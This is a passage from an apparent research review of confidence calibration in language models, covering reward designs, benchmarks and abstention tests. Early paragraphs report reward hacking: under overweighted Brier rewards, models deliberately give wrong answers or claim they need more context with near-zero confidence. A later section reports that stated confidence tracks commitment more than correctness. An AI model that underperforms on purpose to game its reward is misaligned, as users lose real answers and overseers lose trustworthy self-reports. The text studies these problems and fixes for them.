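One fix is to have the model state a confidence c and reward it with a proper score, but the Brier score alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. It gives a right answer −(1−c)² and a wrong one −c². If the model's best answer has probability p of being right and the model states c = p, its expected reward is −p(1−p). A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets 0, the highest possible reward.

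RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues, adds 1 point for a correct answer to the Brier part of the reward. The expected reward for honest effort becomes p − p(1−p) = p², which rises with p, so trying is always better than failing deliberately. This result depends on how heavily the Brier part is weighted. If its weight is k, the expected reward for honest effort is p − kp(1−p). With k = 3 and p = 0.3, this is −0.33, so deliberate failure, with a reward of 0, is again better.

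Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the Brier version is safe only for k up to 1, and found that models did exploit unsafe rewards on practical datasets. They also showed that, apart from a constant bonus for being right, every safe reward is an average of Kalai's threshold test over many values of t. Rewarding a model for giving an honest percentage is therefore equivalent to testing it under many penalties at once.

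Li and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they trained a model first for accuracy and then only for calibration. Given a simple vector problem, the model replied that it needed more context and stated a confidence of 0.003. Their method, CoCA, trains for both together and has the model state its confidence before it answers. It trains the stated confidence to match the share of correct answers across several attempts at the same question. The calibration reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence, and the accuracy reward affects only the answer. Because the confidence comes first, a system can read it after about 10 tokens and pass a hard question to a larger model before generating an answer.

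CoCA training used only mathematics, and the tests included other subjects. For a 3-billion-parameter model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions, but only from 0.30 to 0.28 on code. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.58 to 0.26 on factual questions. A small separate network that took the 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity as input had a slightly lower ECE on factual questions, 0.21, but its ECE on code was 0.71, compared with 0.16 for CoCA.

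CALIBER has the model state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The first estimate has the same target as CoCA's, and the second is scored on whether that particular answer was right. Finlay and colleagues again trained only on mathematics. The table gives the ECE of their 30-billion-parameter model alongside the best result from four methods that ask for confidence once.

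| Test | Accuracy with CALIBER | Reward for accuracy only | Best single confidence | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 82% | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (science) | 58% | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57% | 0.418 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 5% | 0.942 | 0.374 | 0.399 |

Calibration learned from mathematics carried over to science and trivia. When the researchers swapped the two targets, ECE was higher on all three new subjects, including 0.256 on TriviaQA, so the pairing of target and position helps. The single-confidence column makes one rival, a simplified version of CoCA, look better than it is. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, but it gave nearly every problem the same confidence, and its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.51, compared with 0.80 for CALIBER.

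SimpleQA is the hardest test of extrapolation in the table. The model trained only for accuracy was right 5% of the time but was almost always close to certain. CALIBER removed more than half of this overconfidence, but average confidence was still far above 5%. A model that had learned from mathematics how often it tends to be right would be overconfident in this way on questions it nearly always gets wrong.

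### Fifteen models and one volunteer

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, measured stated confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. Fifty each concern spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, like the colour of the kiosk. Each model answered every question three times with a percentage. The researchers scored each percentage by its squared error, as in the Brier reward above, so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% scores 0.1875.

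Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with calibrated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that did better. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but scored 0.121 at high effort.

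Two models beat the human score of 0.105 by 0.002, but that score came from a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so a difference this small means little. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions, compared with 70.5% for the volunteer. If each had stated their average accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Gemini improved on that by 0.040 and the volunteer by 0.103, which suggests that the volunteer was better at telling which answers were right.

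On the unknowable questions, the strongest models usually stated 25% confidence, which would be correct if they were guessing, but they were right far more often than that. The wrong options may have been easier to rule out than the researchers intended. Models can more easily tell that they don't know an answer when the question is obviously obscure than when it asks for the birthday of a person they have barely read about.

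### Confidence or commitment

A model's stated confidence might measure something other than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models then chose, in a step they had not been told about, whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted that choice with how well it predicted correctness.

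Across four models and two tests, the AUROC for the choice typically exceeded the AUROC for correctness by 0.13 when the models picked their confidence from ten verbal levels, and by 0.20 when they gave a number. For token probabilities, the typical difference was 0.02. Token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

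Stated confidence seems to include a readiness to stand by an answer that has little to do with the evidence for it. It predicts whether a model will give or withhold an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. A model that withholds every answer below some confidence level could produce this gap even if its confidence were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choice, but it separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. The gap between predicting choice and predicting correctness also appeared in four reasoning models.

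Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked inside three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for an estimate of accuracy and for the confidence the model would state. In one model, a weighted sum of internal activity had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts. Another weighted sum predicted the percentage the model would state. The two sets of weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. This is weak evidence that the two are separate, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Stronger evidence comes from a system they built that reads the internal estimate and pushes the stated percentage towards it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Using the system requires access to the model's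 internal activity.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Accurate confidence helps only if the model acts on it. According to Moon, when Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models the threshold t, the models abstained more as t rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that never answers.

Moon tested 12 training checkpoints of smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At t = 0.75 they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising t, which increases the penalty for a wrong answer, had little effect. With the added line, going from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, and without it the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. One checkpoint made inconsistent decisions on 40%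 of the questions, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one.

The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy does not fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

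Training on the rule helped only partly. Moon trained one model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold it had not seen, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. When Moon asked it to reply in a few words, the share it answered at 0.75 rose from 1% to over 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request also undid its tendency to abstain.

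An engineer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by recalibrating P(True) on questions with known answers and showing only the answers that pass. This guarantees that the system answers fewer questions as t rises. It worked well at t = 0.5 when the calibration questions came from the same source as the test. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, the system did worse at t = 0.75 than it would have by never answering.

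Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found the same limit with a better filter. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on 2,000 trivia questions to judge the original model's answers. On new questions from the same dataset, the system answered 31% of them instead of 20%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, the filter still beat the recalibrated P(True), but both scored below a system that always abstains.
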